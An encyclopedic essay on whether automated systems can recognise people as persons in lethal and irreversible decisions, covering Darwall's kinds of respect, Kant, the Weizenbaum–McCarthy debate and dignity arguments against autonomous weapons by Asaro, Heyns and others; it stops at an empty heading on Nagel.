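# Whether automated systems can recognise people as persons in lethal and irreversible decisions

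## What recognising a person means, and which decisions are at issue

Some decisions end a life or do irreparable harm, as when a soldier fires on a stranger, a judge passes a death sentence, or a doctor switches off a ventilator. Computers now take part in some decisions of this kind, and people have long debated what that means for those affected. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum held that people should not give some decisions to computers. Later critics of autonomous weapons have argued that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity, the worth that every person has simply as a person and that forbids treating anyone as a mere thing. Others answer that respect lies in how people treat one another, whatever tools they use, or that people can show respect through machines they control.

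Recognising someone as a person, in the sense at issue, means giving the fact that he is a person its proper weight when deciding what to do to him. This differs from identifying him as human. A camera program may correctly label a shape "human", and a sniper looking for a target does much the same, but either could do so without giving that fact any weight.

In an imaginary case, a man carrying a long object walks towards a guarded fence at dusk. Sensors track him, and a system classifies him as a threat. The object could be a rifle or a pipe, and he could be an attacker or a labourer taking a short cut home. A guard is on duty, and a gun covers the approach.

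### Respect for persons and respect for merit

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall supplied the standard vocabulary in his 1977 paper "Two Kinds of Respect". Moralists claim that everyone is entitled to respect, yet most people also think that a person may or may not deserve it. As Lingle explains in *Rethinking Respect*, Darwall resolved this conflict by arguing that "respect" refers to two distinct attitudes.

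He defined recognition respect as "a disposition to weigh appropriately some feature or fact in one's deliberations". Lueck, in *Contempt, Respect, and Recognition*, illustrates this with a judge at a criminal trial. Anyone who respects the judge in this way takes the mere fact that he is the judge as a reason not to interrupt, insult or bribe him. The relevant fact can also be that someone is a person. A driver waiting for a stranger to cross the road slowly knows nothing about his character and may find him irritating, but the fact that he is a person is enough to rule out pushing him along with the car.

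Appraisal respect is esteem for merit. Lueck's example is a student who tells her teacher that he forgot to deduct a point from her exam. The teacher respects her for her honesty, and respects her more if that point might decide whether she passes. People earn this kind of respect, and it comes in degrees. Recognition respect for persons requires no merit and, on Lueck's reading, has no degrees, because you either take proper account of the fact that someone is a person or you do not. The guard at the fence has no basis for thinking well or badly of the man, so any respect she owes him is recognition respect.

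We can take careful account of someone without recognising him as a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Respect* (2003), we always respect things from some perspective, so we might regard the same individual as a bearer of rights, a superb singer or a threat to our security, and respond differently in each case. Some philosophers use the term "obstacle respect" for the kind a tennis player has for an opponent's strong backhand. A guard who watches the man's pace and the object in his hands may have a great deal of obstacle respect for him without weighing the fact that he is a person.

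Recognising a person might require a particular attitude, or only certain behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in some uses respect is simply behaviour, as when drivers respect the speed limit by staying under it. Philosophers more often mean an attitude that the behaviour expresses. On this view, a teenager who despises adults but is polite to her friend's parents to get the car behaves respectfully but does not respect them. Lingle places respect for rights closer to behaviour. She holds that we can normally respect other people's rights almost as a matter of course, by acting in some ways and not in others, though she thinks this sort of respect derives from a more fully psychological kind.

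Darwall later argued that respect requires more than correct conduct. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall (2007) imagines someone who scrupulously avoids stepping on other people's feet but denies that anyone has the authority to demand this of him. In Darwall's view, he respects a rule about feet but not the people, because respecting them requires accepting that they can make claims on him and hold him to account if he ignores them. Suppose that the system at the fence never fires on anyone with raised hands. On a purely behavioural test, that may be all the respect a surrendering man can ask for in that moment. On Darwall's later account, it also matters whether anyone involved accepts that he has the authority to demand it.

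Recognition does not by itself settle whether the guard may shoot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think people can forfeit their claim to respect by committing terrible crimes, while others hold that even torturers remain persons whom we must respect, although they may have lost their right to freedom and perhaps to life. Someone who holds the second view can allow the guard to kill an attacker and still insist that his being a person limits when and how she does it. Lueck reports that Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher on whom most of this literature draws, applied this idea to punishment and ruled out penalties such as quartering a man or having dogs tear him apart, whatever the man had done.

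### Kant's rule against treating people merely as means

Kant also gave the best-known account of what respect for persons requires. His Formula of Humanity is that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means", in the translation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Treating Persons as Means* uses. The word "merely" is important because people can use each other as means without doing wrong, as when waiters use customers to get tips and customers use waiters to get dinner.

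A false promise is different. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant describes a man in distress who borrows money and promises to repay it at a fixed time, knowing he will not be able to. The lender cannot agree to what is really happening, which is a transfer of money that will never come back. On one modern reading of Kant, the promise is wrong because it conceals the borrower's plan and so prevents the lender from choosing whether to contribute to it. On other readings, the lender could not share the borrower's aim without giving up aims of his own, such as paying the rent.

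According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when Kant called persons ends in themselves, he meant that a person is a limit on what others may do in pursuit of their goals. He was not using "end" in its ordinary sense of something we try to bring about. Thomas Hobbes had written that a man's worth is his price, meaning what others would give for the use of his power. Kant accepted that people have a price if we consider them only as animals in the system of nature, but he held that a person has dignity, a worth above all price. On the most common reading, this means that nothing else can replace a person or be exchanged for him.

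The ban on using people is narrower than it may seem. Consider an usher at a concert who pushes a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall through a balcony railing. On a broad definition, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the usher uses the spectator, because she does something to the spectator in order to save the child. On a narrower definition she does not, because using someone also requires intending that person's presence or participation to contribute to your goal, and the spectator was only in her way. The guard who shoots the man at the fence likewise gains nothing from his being there. A critic who says that the shot treated the man as a thing may therefore need the other half of Kant's formula, the command to treat people as ends. Kant thought that we can violate that command without using anyone, for instance by showing contempt.

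### What makes a decision irreversible

A decision is irreversible when nobody can undo its harm or adequately compensate for it. Killings, executions and the withdrawal of life support are the central cases. Most official mistakes are easier to repair. A driver who receives a parking fine by mistake can contest it and get the money back. Wrongful imprisonment is harder to repair, because nobody can give a man back ten years, but he can still appeal, be released, hear an official admit the error and decide what he thinks of the apology.

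If the gun has killed the man at the fence and he was carrying a pipe, he cannot appeal against the classification. Engineers may find and correct the fault, which helps the next person who walks that way. Someone can apologise to his family, but not to him. On Darwall's account of rights, a person who suffers an injury has a standing of his own to demand compensation, to waive it or to forgive. After a killing, other members of the moral community can still demand that the wrongdoer answer for what she did, and a court can try her, but the victim can no longer forgive her.

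In a lethal decision, recognition has to happen before the shot, or earlier still, when someone sets the rules for shooting. An official who ignored a driver's side of the story can listen to it at the appeal, but once a man has been killed, no one can give proper weight to the fact that he is a person when deciding what to do to him.

Waiting can also be irreversible. If the object is a rifle and the guard holds fire, people behind the fence may die, and they are persons too. A mistaken shot is more serious because a killing can't be undone, but that doesn't settle how the guard should weigh it against the risk of a fatal delay.

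### Degrees of automation

A machine can play a larger or smaller part in such a decision. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks options, such as targets or risk scores, for a person to approve. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The same fence, sensors and gun could fit any of these descriptions, depending on how the army connects them.

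| Arrangement at the fence | What the system does | What the guard does | If the guard does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Marks the man as a threat on a screen | Decides, and fires the gun herself | No shot |
| Human in the loop | Aims the gun and requests approval | Approves or refuses this shot | No shot |
| Human on the loop | Aims, and fires after a short delay | Watches, and can cancel | The gun fires |
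| Autonomous weapon | Selects the man as a target and fires | Has no further part after switching the system on | The gun fires |

Decision support often involves a human in the loop, because if a program only proposes targets, a person has to act on the proposal. Decision support is also used where no weapons are involved, as when a judge reads a risk score before sentencing.

According to *Warfare* (2026), an introductory entry on lethal autonomous weapons, the difference between having a human on the loop and out of it is generally one of degree. A sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area is an autonomous weapon, yet a commander can switch it off. The US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, both defences against incoming fire, may also allow human control, but a person monitors and reacts far more slowly than the machine does. Definitions of "on the loop" also vary.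 *Warfare* applies the term to a self-aiming rifle that chooses when to fire at a target a person has selected. Under the stricter definition, in which the system acts unless somebody stops it, that rifle is closer to having a human in the loop, because it will not fire until a person selects a target.

A drone is not necessarily an autonomous weapon. The operator of a remotely operated drone may make every decision about force, as the Turkish broadcaster A News points out in a report on treaty talks in Geneva. Some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence, but all of them can start an attack based on sensor data and a stored description of the target, so the person who activated the weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. Public information does not always establish how much a human was involved in a particular attack.

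None of these labels specifies how good the human involvement is. A guard in the loop may have four minutes and a clear picture, or four seconds and a red square on a screen. The demand for meaningful human control addresses this by requiring that people have enough knowledge, time and power over a system for its actions to count as theirs.

### Three questions that the debate runs together

Whether a machine can itself recognise a person is a question about the system and what goes on in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who respects others as typically a conscious, rational being who can respond to them intentionally, hold values and be held accountable for failures of respect. Someone who thinks of recognition as a pattern of conduct will require less of the machine.

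People may be able to express recognition through a machine, in which case the designers, commanders and legislators do the recognising and the machine is their instrument. According to the same encyclopedia entry, rules, laws and institutions can express respect or disrespect although they are not persons. Its examples are laws against torture, which express respect for human beings, and the institution of slavery, which is profoundly disrespectful of them. Engineers who design the fence system to call out a warning and wait for a reply could say that they did so because whoever approaches will be a person.

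When a guard uses an automated gun, whether she can change the outcome by recognising the target as a person depends on what she can see at the time, how long she has to decide, and whether her refusal stops the gun.

The answers can differ within a single case. The engineers may express recognition of people in general by building in the warning and the wait. But if the gun then fires without anyone's approval, nobody can look at this man, see a labourer with a pipe and call off the shot. If the guard instead has a good camera, several minutes and the final say, her recognition can change what happens to him even if the system has none of its own.

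Much confusion comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to another. A critic may argue that because a machine cannot respect anyone, the people who use it show no respect either. That conclusion needs a further argument about what people can express through their tools. A defender of a weapon may argue that because a human being approved every strike, someone recognised each target as a person. But approval shows at most that the person giving it could have refused, not whether she thought about the man at the fence or only about the red square.

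## Weizenbaum's view that some decisions should not be given to computers

During the Vietnam War, the American military used computer programs to help select targets. In a 1972 essay, Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor of computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that officials who relied on such programs had given up decisions they still believed they were making. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* he went further, arguing that people should not give computers certain decisions at all, even if the computers would sometimes get them right. Unlike the essay's complaint, which was about programs that nobody understands, this argument would apply equally to a program that everybody understood.

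Weizenbaum knew from his own work how easily people credit a machine with understanding. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords in what users typed and turning their sentences into questions. Berry recounts in *The Limits of Computation* that Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program and how intimately they addressed it. They behaved as if somebody were listening to them, although ELIZA did not understand what they typed.

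### Target-selection programs in Vietnam

Weizenbaum's *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) compares two kinds of program. Mathlab, an early program for doing mathematics, was based on explicit theories. If a user thought a result was wrong and had ruled out a programming error, he had to be disagreeing with a particular piece of mathematics, which he could look up and dispute. The target-selection systems in Vietnam and the war games in the Pentagon had no such theory behind them. Teams of programmers had built them, often over many years, from whatever techniques worked, and most of those programmers had left by the time anyone used the systems.

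Weizenbaum thought this meant that the military was making decisions by rules nobody could state, and that nobody could safely change those rules, because a substantial change to a program no one understands will probably break it. He quoted a warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that human criticism of a machine may be ineffective until long after it is relevant, which in a bombing raid would be too late to help the people in the village.

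Weizenbaum's father used to invoke the ultimate authority by telling him "it is written". Weizenbaum could then read the text, imagine its author, infer the author's values, and agree or disagree. He thought the Pentagon's computer systems had no authors in this sense, so there was nobody whose reasoning could be disputed. He concluded that "no human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says'".

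This claim is too strong if taken literally, and Weizenbaum did not hold to it. In the same essay he insisted that computer scientists are responsible for the consequences of their work, and he called it thoroughly immoral to build something harmful on the excuse that somebody else would. The claim is more plausible as a description of how people behave. Weizenbaum observed that a bomber pilot is already at an enormous psychological distance from his victims, because he never sees their village or the burning children. He thought computers had a more insidious effect on policymakers, who handed over their decisions while imagining that they still framed and answered the questions.

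Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, drew a practical rule from the same worry. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason"*, Kuipers (1976) wrote that until we know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility, it should be clear to everyone that some human being is responsible for whatever a machine does. Under this rule we know whom to blame, but that person may not understand what happened. A court could hold a general to account for a mistaken strike even if he had no idea why the program had picked that village.

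In *Schlecht gealtert* ("Aged badly"), the historian Philipp Sarasin (2022) doubts that ignorance of a program's workings matters so much. He points out that we don't understand how many of our tools work, and it does not follow that we hand our reason over to them. He is right about most tools. A driver who knows nothing about brakes can still tell whether the car has stopped. But an officer who receives a list of targets may have no comparable way to check it, and then he can only trust the program or ignore it. So Weizenbaum's complaint is strongest where the user cannot see whether the output is right.

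Weizenbaum objected to the Vietnam programs partly because he thought the military was doing things that nobody should do by any method. In 1979 he gave computer scientists what he regarded as a minimal rule, which Fuchs-Kittowski (2023), in *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason*, records as "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". Fuchs-Kittowski applies the rule to autonomous weapons and armed drones because he thinks distance from the killing lowers people's inhibitions about it. But the rule covers only acts that are already wrong. The main argument of Weizenbaum's book is about decisions that a person could rightly make, such as a judge's sentence, and the rule does not settle whether a computer may take those over.

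The book also contains a story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. According to the University of St Andrews lecture slides *Computer Power and Human Reason*, they thought moral opposition to the bombing was not enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. Weizenbaum saw this as typical of a technological habit of mind. In 1972 he had said that a simple man asks of a thing "is it good?", while technology asks "will it work?"

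### Correct decisions on an unacceptable basis

The book's subtitle is *From Judgment to Calculation*, and Weizenbaum made a related distinction between deciding, which a program can do by applying a procedure to the options, and choosing, which requires judgement and which he reserved for human beings. He took part of this contrast from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, whom he quoted as writing that the makers of American policy prided themselves on being rational and "did not judge; they calculated". Suppose a program ranks prisoners for release by their predicted risk of reoffending. It can decide between two prisoners, but somebody first had to choose that criterion, and might have given weight to a dying parent or to ten years of good conduct.

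Weizenbaum accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, since, he said, they can flip coins in more sophisticated ways than the most patient human being. But he argued, in a passage that Berry quotes, that they should not be given such tasks. Even when a program got the answer right, it would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

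If a judge convicts a guilty man by tossing a coin, the verdict is correct, but the man can fairly complain that nobody considered his case. A good program differs from a coin because it takes account of relevant evidence. Weizenbaum therefore had to explain what is missing from a decision that uses the right evidence and gets the right result.

Weizenbaum wrote that he saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer could in principle attain, and he repeated the line in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976). He did not say that computers lacked the intelligence to make these decisions, and he thought it wrong to argue that they cannot do something merely because we do not yet know how to make them do it. Readers have nevertheless often taken him to predict that machines would never match human thought, and Sarasin still reads the book that way.

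Weizenbaum thought computers differ from people in how they come to know things. People learn about human life by growing up among other people, and a computer's experience of the world must be different. He therefore held that its intelligence will always be alien to human intelligence "with respect to a certain range of human affairs". A judge deciding whether a thief's remorse is sincere can draw on her own memories of feeling ashamed and of making apologies she did not mean, but on this view a computer will never have felt shame, however clever it becomes.

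Weizenbaum based this view on computers not being human, rather than on what they are made of. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Joseph Weizenbaum Quotes*, he wrote that "no other organism, and certainly no computer" can be made to confront human problems in human terms. The argument would also rule out a wise and kind visitor from another planet as a judge of human beings.

### The surgeon and the whole person

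John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence at Stanford, wrote a hostile review of the book, and Weizenbaum replied in April 1976. The reply contains Weizenbaum's clearest account of what it means to recognise someone as a person. He held that an individual is dehumanised "whenever he is treated as less than a whole person", and explained this with the example of a surgeon.

Weizenbaum accepted that a surgeon could not cut into living flesh without some psychological distance from the patient, and that all of us need a clinical attitude in many situations. But he thought the surgeon should keep seeing the patient as a whole person "somewhere in his inner being". He believed that many surgeons fail to do this and, after years of seeing patients mainly as objects to cut and sew, come to see them as nothing more. Eventually, he thought, they see everyone that way, including themselves.

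So a surgeon may set aside nearly everything about a patient while he operates, as long as the fact that this is a person could still make him stop. The guard at the fence might likewise concentrate on the man's hands and pace, and still be ready to lower her gun when she sees a labourer with a pipe. The surgeons Weizenbaum complained of were in direct contact with their patients, so he clearly did not think human decision-makers recognise people automatically. Their capacity to see a whole person had withered, whereas he thought a computer could not have that capacity at all.

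Unlike a surgeon cutting a patient, a soldier who fires on an enemy is not trying to help him. Weizenbaum's reply to McCarthy does not explain what it would mean to keep seeing a target as a whole person while killing him. An opponent of autonomous weapons who uses Weizenbaum's argument has to supply that explanation.

Weizenbaum cared even more about how patients see themselves. He feared that therapy from a computer would encourage people to regard themselves as mere objects, and would spread an image of humanity that was "prohibitively costly" to human culture. McCarthy saw no objection to a program that cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the brain, also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what the patient loses in the process.

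### The argument step by step

Put in order, the argument of the book and the reply to McCarthy runs roughly as follows.

1. Some decisions, such as a judge's or a psychiatrist's, require whoever makes them to treat the person affected as a whole person.
2. Treating someone as a whole person takes an understanding of human affairs that comes only from living a human life.
3. A computer, however intelligent, acquires its knowledge through a different kind of experience.
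4. A computer therefore cannot treat the person as a whole person, and its decision must rest on some other basis.
5. Nobody should accept a decision of this kind on such a basis, even when the decision is correct.
6. People therefore ought not to give these decisions to computers.

The 1972 complaint is a separate reason for the same conclusion. If nobody can explain how a program reached a decision, nobody can properly challenge the decision or answer for it. This objection would apply to an opaque program even if the program understood human life perfectly.

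### McCarthy's replies

McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, argued that different experience does not necessarily produce an alien mind. He pointed out that people who are deaf, mute and blind experience the world very differently from everyone else, yet develop world-views "surprisingly similar" to other people's. If so, a computer's unusual experience need not prevent it from understanding people.

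This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that understanding depends on the usual senses. But a deaf-blind child still gets hungry, hurts herself, depends on her parents and learns that she will die, and Weizenbaum could say that experiences like these are what matter. He would then have to say which of them a judge or a psychiatrist needs, and why. He was reluctant to discuss this. In a passage from the book quoted in the preface to *Human-like Computers*, he called the difference between human and machine socialisation so obvious that even asking about it was "ludicrous, if indeed not obscene".

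McCarthy also wanted to treat machine psychotherapy as an empirical matter. One question he proposed for a public debate was whether it would be immoral to try to write a program that gave psychiatric treatment, assuming the customary medical precautions for testing efficacy and side effects. He did not claim that such a program existed, and he thought work on one was premature. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist at Stanford, took a similar view of therapy programs in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*. He asked whether ELIZA's users had really been confused, or whether many of them found the exchange useful while knowing that they were at best talking to themselves. He also asked whether anyone could show by experiment that such programs help. He was sceptical, but did not think his scepticism settled the question.

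McCarthy's test would detect some of what worried Weizenbaum. Their disagreement about lobotomy, for instance, was mainly about words. McCarthy preferred to say that the operation does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities, so it would fail a proper trial. Researchers could also ask patients in a trial whether they had come to think of themselves as objects. Weizenbaum most feared a gradual change in a whole culture's idea of what a person is, which would be much harder to measure, though he gave no evidence that it would happen.

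Trials raise a further difficulty when the decision is to kill. They can show that a program makes fewer mistakes than people do, which matters a great deal to everyone it might otherwise have harmed. Doctors already perform irreversible operations on such evidence. But a low error rate doesn't refute premise 5, because Weizenbaum objected even to a computer's correct decisions. Someone who accepts McCarthy's test as sufficient has to reject that premise and hold that a person's only legitimate interest is in the outcome.

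McCarthy also answered the Vietnam example. He said that when the Defense Department feeds wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, we should criticise the assumptions, not rationality. That seems right when somebody can find the assumptions, but Weizenbaum complained that nobody could find them in the target-selection programs.

### Is the objection technical or moral?

Kuipers accepted much of what Weizenbaum said about alien minds. If we ever built an intelligent computer, he wrote, there would "inevitably be an enormous cultural gulf between it and humans". A psychiatrist must share a good deal of culture with a patient, as must a judge with the people who come before her, and he thought social scientists could work out how much. A computer would share too little to do either job. But Kuipers called this a technical judgement, not a moral one.

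The distinction matters because a technical objection can stop applying. If a computer is unsuitable only because it lacks the common culture, a computer that acquired enough of it would be suitable. The objection would also apply to some people, such as a judge sent to a country whose customs she does not know. Weizenbaum's use of "ought" suggests a more permanent objection.

I think Kuipers has the stronger argument on premises 2 to 4. They describe what a computer lacks, and a lack of understanding is the same general kind of defect as poor eyesight in a pilot. It is still wrong to put an unfit pilot in charge of an aircraft, so a technical defect can give us a moral reason. For his objection to hold however much computers improve, Weizenbaum needed either to show that the defect is permanent or to rely on premise 5 alone and explain why the basis of a correct decision matters.

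Lederberg found one "persuasive kernel" in the book, and it supports the claim of permanence. He agreed that compassion and judgement need the lifelong experience of having been human, "in a word, of having shared love". He thought it unlikely that machines would ever have this experience, and undesirable that they should. He added that we must make equally sure that the people we trust for ethical leadership justify our trust on the same grounds; this test would also exclude a human judge who had no compassion.

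### Buchanan's review

Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, reconstructs the book's argument in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976). In this reconstruction, Weizenbaum holds that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because some human experience cannot be described in a language. He concludes that it is wrong to have computers deal with human affairs.

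He doubted that the idea of a whole person was as simple as Weizenbaum supposed. We sometimes want to be anonymous, as when we vote. An official who counts ballots should know nothing about the voters' characters or troubles, and nobody thinks she dehumanises them. This is a fair objection to Weizenbaum's wording. It is weaker if recognising someone means giving proper weight to the fact that he is a person, because the official does that by counting every ballot once. Still, it follows that a decision can respect people while ignoring most of what makes them individuals, so a fairly simple procedure may sometimes be enough.

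Buchanan also warned that someone could take the argument to the extreme of treating even the worst human decision-makers as better qualified than any program could ever be. He preferred to ask how people and programs could work together. He suggested that a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override it. The program becomes less dangerous if it can show its reasoning from problem to solution and users can question its assumptions.

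These proposals answer the 1972 complaint because they would give people something to dispute, much as later laws on automated decisions try to do. They would not satisfy Weizenbaum's objection in his 1976 book, which was to the basis of the decision, even when everyone could inspect it. They also depend on a manager having the time and confidence to disagree.

Buchanan's sharpest criticism was that Weizenbaum often refused to give reasons. In the book, Weizenbaum discussed research on recombinant DNA, in which biologists combine genetic material from different organisms. He suggested that the duty not to treat life as an object was reason enough to stop the research and did not even need stating. Buchanan replied that if it is mad to treat people as objects, it is equally mad to assume that one's own decisions about research need no justification. Premise 5 has the same weakness, because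 Weizenbaum asserted that nobody should accept a computer's basis for a verdict and mostly relied on readers to share his revulsion.

### Systems trained on human language

Programs like ChatGPT learn from enormous quantities of text that people have written. Of the premises, this most challenges premise 3, that a computer's experience differs from ours. These systems have no childhood, but their training material includes many descriptions of childhood, along with court judgments, confessions and letters of condolence. Their answers about shame or grief are often hard to tell from a thoughtful person's. At least in conversation, the difference that Kuipers thought inevitable seems smaller than he expected.

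The argument then depends more on premise 2, because a defender of Weizenbaum must say that reading about a human life is no substitute for living one. Weizenbaum believed something like this. In a conversation that *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence* introduces, he spoke of "a living truth that cannot be put into words". If a judge needs to know truths of this kind, no amount of text will supply them. But this view is hard to test. People also learn much about lives unlike their own from novels and testimony, and we expect a judge who has never been poor to learn about poverty that way.

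Fuchs-Kittowski defends Weizenbaum on different grounds. He argues that a psychotherapist must understand the client's specific situation, and that a computer cannot because it has no feelings. He recalls that Weizenbaum, when asked whether a computer could write a poem, saw no reason why it couldn't produce a beautiful one if people had given it many good ones, but said that a poet wants to tell us something. By the same reasoning, a program could produce a humane and perceptive court judgment without anyone having meant it. Researchers now test machines' moral judgments directly, but in Weizenbaum's view a high score would show only that the decisions were often correct, which he had already conceded they might be.

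The 1972 complaint has become harder to dismiss. Kuipers thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that anyone could solve the difficult problems of intelligence without a deep theory, and he expected understanding to come with success. But developers of language models have got remarkable results by training very large networks whose workings they understand only in part. Lederberg came closer when he predicted that some complex programs would have to grow from their own dynamics because people could not write them out in detail. He concluded that we should not trust such a program merely because its designers were intelligent, and should treat it as an experiment that only experience can validate.

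A language model can also explain a decision on request. This sounds like what Buchanan wanted, but an explanation can be plausible without describing what produced the decision. Suppose the system at the fence reports that it classified the man as a threat because of how he carried the object. The guard can argue with that explanation, as Weizenbaum could argue with what was written, but she may have no way of knowing whether it was the real reason.

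## The view that being killed by a machine's decision violates human dignity

Weizenbaum did not explain what it would mean to keep seeing a man as a whole person while killing him. Critics of autonomous weapons need an explanation, because they want to stop machines from carrying out even killings that the law of war allows. Many of them say that a machine's decision to kill someone violates his dignity, but they disagree about what is wrong with it.

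To separate this claim from worries about accuracy, suppose that the man at the fence is an enemy soldier in wartime and is holding a rifle. The fully autonomous gun classifies him correctly and kills him without anyone approving the shot. A human guard could lawfully have shot him too, so if the killing wronged him, it was not because he was misidentified.

### Asaro on the authority to kill

Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, distinguishes the empirical question of whether a computer could make life-and-death decisions acceptably well from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all. Asaro, a philosopher who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thinks the law already answers the moral question.

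The law of war protects civilians from attack unless they take a direct part in the fighting. According to guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a civilian does so only if their act is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is designed to help one side against the other. Applying these tests requires interpreting the civilian's intentions and situation, which is more than sorting people into two groups, as a good enough program could do. Asaro concludes that the law gives human combatants a duty to deliberate about the lives they might take, rather than prescribing a calculation.

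Asaro also argues that at every level of an army, from the commander-in-chief to the private, a human being holds both the authority to use force and the responsibility for using it. An officer can transfer this authority only to another responsible person, whose conduct he must then oversee. The gun at the fence is not responsible for anything, so it never acquires the guard's authority to kill the man.

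He compares this with a trial. He sees due process as the right to question the rules and how officials apply them, and to appeal to human understanding. He thinks a program that replaced judges and juries would destroy that right, however good its verdicts were, so "justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes".

Asaro argues that the gun violates the man's right to life and that the army also damages the practice of justice. He requires a considered human decision in every use of lethal force, so his argument protects soldiers as well as civilians, and he extends it to policing and border control. Even if a program could tell rifles from pipes more reliably than any guard, he would have it advise the guard and leave the decision to her.

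The comparison with a trial is less convincing in war, because an enemy soldier gets no hearing from a human guard either. Asaro is right that the law of war addresses human beings, but states wrote most of it when there were no other combatants to address, so its wording is weak evidence that they meant to exclude machines. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who oppose a ban, had described the objection to machine killing as a moral principle that people either accept or do not. Asaro replied that the law implies the principle, but someone who reads the law differently still needs a moral reason to accept it.

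### Heyns on arbitrary killing and the appeal to humanity

Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, brought the argument to the UN Human Rights Council in a 2013 report. He asked readers to assume that autonomous weapons could obey the law of war and would save lives on average. Even then, he wrote, we would have to ask whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, enemy fighters included, and if it is, no level of technical competence could justify it.

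He believed it was wrong to let a machine decide to kill, because a human being has to make that decision and accept the moral burden of each life lost. Machines, he said, "lack morality and mortality". He also pointed out that soldiers, though capable of depravity, sometimes show more mercy than the law demands, which an army of machines built to meet the legal minimum would never do.

In a later article, Heyns (2017) distinguished the right to life from the right to dignity. The right to life protects people against arbitrary killing, which he illustrated with the mandatory death penalty. When a legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die, no judge can consider whether a particular defendant should. People who program or activate an autonomous weapon likewise decide to kill before they know the circumstances.

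A defender of the weapons could reply that a computer is less arbitrary than a frightened soldier because it applies the same criteria every time. Heyns answered that war seldom presents the same situation twice, and that a consistent rule may be too blunt to do justice to each case. This answer weakens as machines improve, since engineers might program the gun at the fence to detect things that a tired guard would miss. But his demand that a person consider this particular man does not depend on the machine's rules being blunt.

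The argument from dignity is about the target's position. Heyns wrote that an autonomous weapon reduces him to an object that has to be destroyed, and that he has no way, "futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". Suppose an enemy soldier at a guarded fence is obviously a terrified boy of eighteen. The law would let the guard shoot him, but she might see his face and decide not to, whereas an automated gun programmed to follow the law would fire. Engineers could program the gun to spare anyone who looks terrified, and then he might survive, but he still could not ask anybody for mercy.

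Heyns admitted that many people killed by modern armies have no real chance to make such an appeal. But he thought the hope of one had never completely disappeared, and that legalising autonomous weapons would remove it. So he saw a loss for the man at the fence and for everyone else, because we would all live in a world where machines have power of life and death over people.

Heyns's position has its own difficulty, because he did not object to machines that remain under meaningful human control and accepted that people can exercise some control from a distance. If a commander sends a weapon into an area that contains no civilians, Heyns regarded the commander as having decided whom to attack, so this might not be a case of full autonomy. By the same reasoning, the officer who placed the gun at the fence may have supplied the human decision. But if what matters is the chance of an appeal,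 control from a distance is not enough, because the terrified boy cannot appeal to an officer who left three hours ago.

### The Kantian version

Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn put the argument in Kant's terms. In a passage quoted by Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, on an ICRC blog, they contrast autonomous weapons with accidents, such as a factory machine crushing a worker when nobody meant it to. They argue that anyone who programs a drone to kill a human being treats "a rational being as if it were merely an object", and so abandons the concept of human dignity.

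On this view, the killing wrongs the victim, and the argument covers soldiers because they are rational beings too. A more accurate drone would be no better, because someone would still have programmed it to kill. But Johnson and Axinn need to explain further how the programmers treat the victim as an object. The army is not using him, just as the usher at the concert was not using the spectator she pushed aside, so the complaint must be that the army fails to treat him as an end. Pop doubts that this distinguishes autonomous weapons from other weapons that kill people against their will.

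In *Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons* (2020), the lawyer Ozlem Ulgen divides the Kantian argument in two. The first part treats dignity as a status that gives people rights and duties, and Ulgen argues that autonomous weapons deny the equality of persons and weaken the duty not to harm others. The second part holds that dignity requires respectful treatment, and Ulgen thinks an army debases human life when it replaces human combatants with machines. In the fence example, the first objection would be that the army no longer deals with the soldier as an equal who has claims on it, and the second would be about how he dies.

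Both complaints would remain if the machine's aim improved, because neither is about aim. Ulgen's objection is also broader than Asaro's or Heyns's. She discusses lethal attacks on human beings in general, and she counts remotely controlled drones as semi-autonomous weapons. Her objection might therefore apply even to a guard who fires the gun by remote control, although the guard makes the decision herself.

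### Nagel on the relation between enemies

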